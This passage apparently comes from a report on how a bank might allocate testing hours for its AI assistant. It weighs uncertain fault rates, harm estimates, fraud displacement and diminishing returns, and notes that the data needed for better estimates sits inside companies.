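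The bank can estimate the chance of finding a wrong answer fairly well, because it finds one every couple of hours. The chance of finding an exposed copy is much harder to estimate. If staff search for 50 hours and find one, the Wilson interval used earlier for wrong answers puts the hourly chance between about 0.35% and 10.5%. The value of another hour of searching would then be between 0.9 and 26. The two tests are equally valuable when the chance is 1.8%, so the bank would still not know which test to prefer after 50 hours of searching.

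Estimates of harm are uncertain too, even after the event. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports of 10 incidents and rated the severity of 10 kinds of harm for each. Their agreement was 0.31 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, which researchers usually call "fair". The sample is tiny, and some reports were incomplete. But the bank's engineer has a harder task than the reviewers, because she has to estimate the harm from a leak that has not happened.

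Testing the bank's assistant for misuse would prevent less harm than fraudsters cause with it, because some of them would switch to another chatbot if it refused. Suppose scam messages written by the assistant lead to 40 units of harm. If three out of four fraudsters would switch, fixing the fault avoids only 10 units. The bank may care about even less than that if the victims are not its customers. The best use of the hour for the bank can therefore differ from the best use for everyone else.

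The value of a test also falls as a team does more of it. In the version where the fee questions are worth 4.5 and the data search 2.5, the engineer should start with the fees. If ten hours of work removes the obvious mistakes and halves the chance of finding another, the next hour on fees is worth 2.25, and she should switch to the data search. A developer who gives behaviour tests the highest priority could therefore be dividing the time well or spending too long on them. The survey did not measure hours, so its results cannot show which is the case.

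Most of the information needed for better estimates is inside companies. Strauss and colleagues (2025) point out that only AI companies can see how people use their models, which failures staff have logged and what their internal tests found. Even a model developer may know little about the bank's assistant. According to the same paper, Anthropic's Clio, a privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered people who used the company's own app but not business customers who built products on its models.

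The bank could collect the missing numbers itself with little extra work. For each testing session, staff would record the risk, the hours spent, the faults found and whether anyone had fixed them three months later. After a year, the bank would have good estimates of two of the formula's three numbers for wrong answers, and rough estimates for fraud requests. For exposed copies of the conversations, it might still have only one or two faults to base an estimate on.
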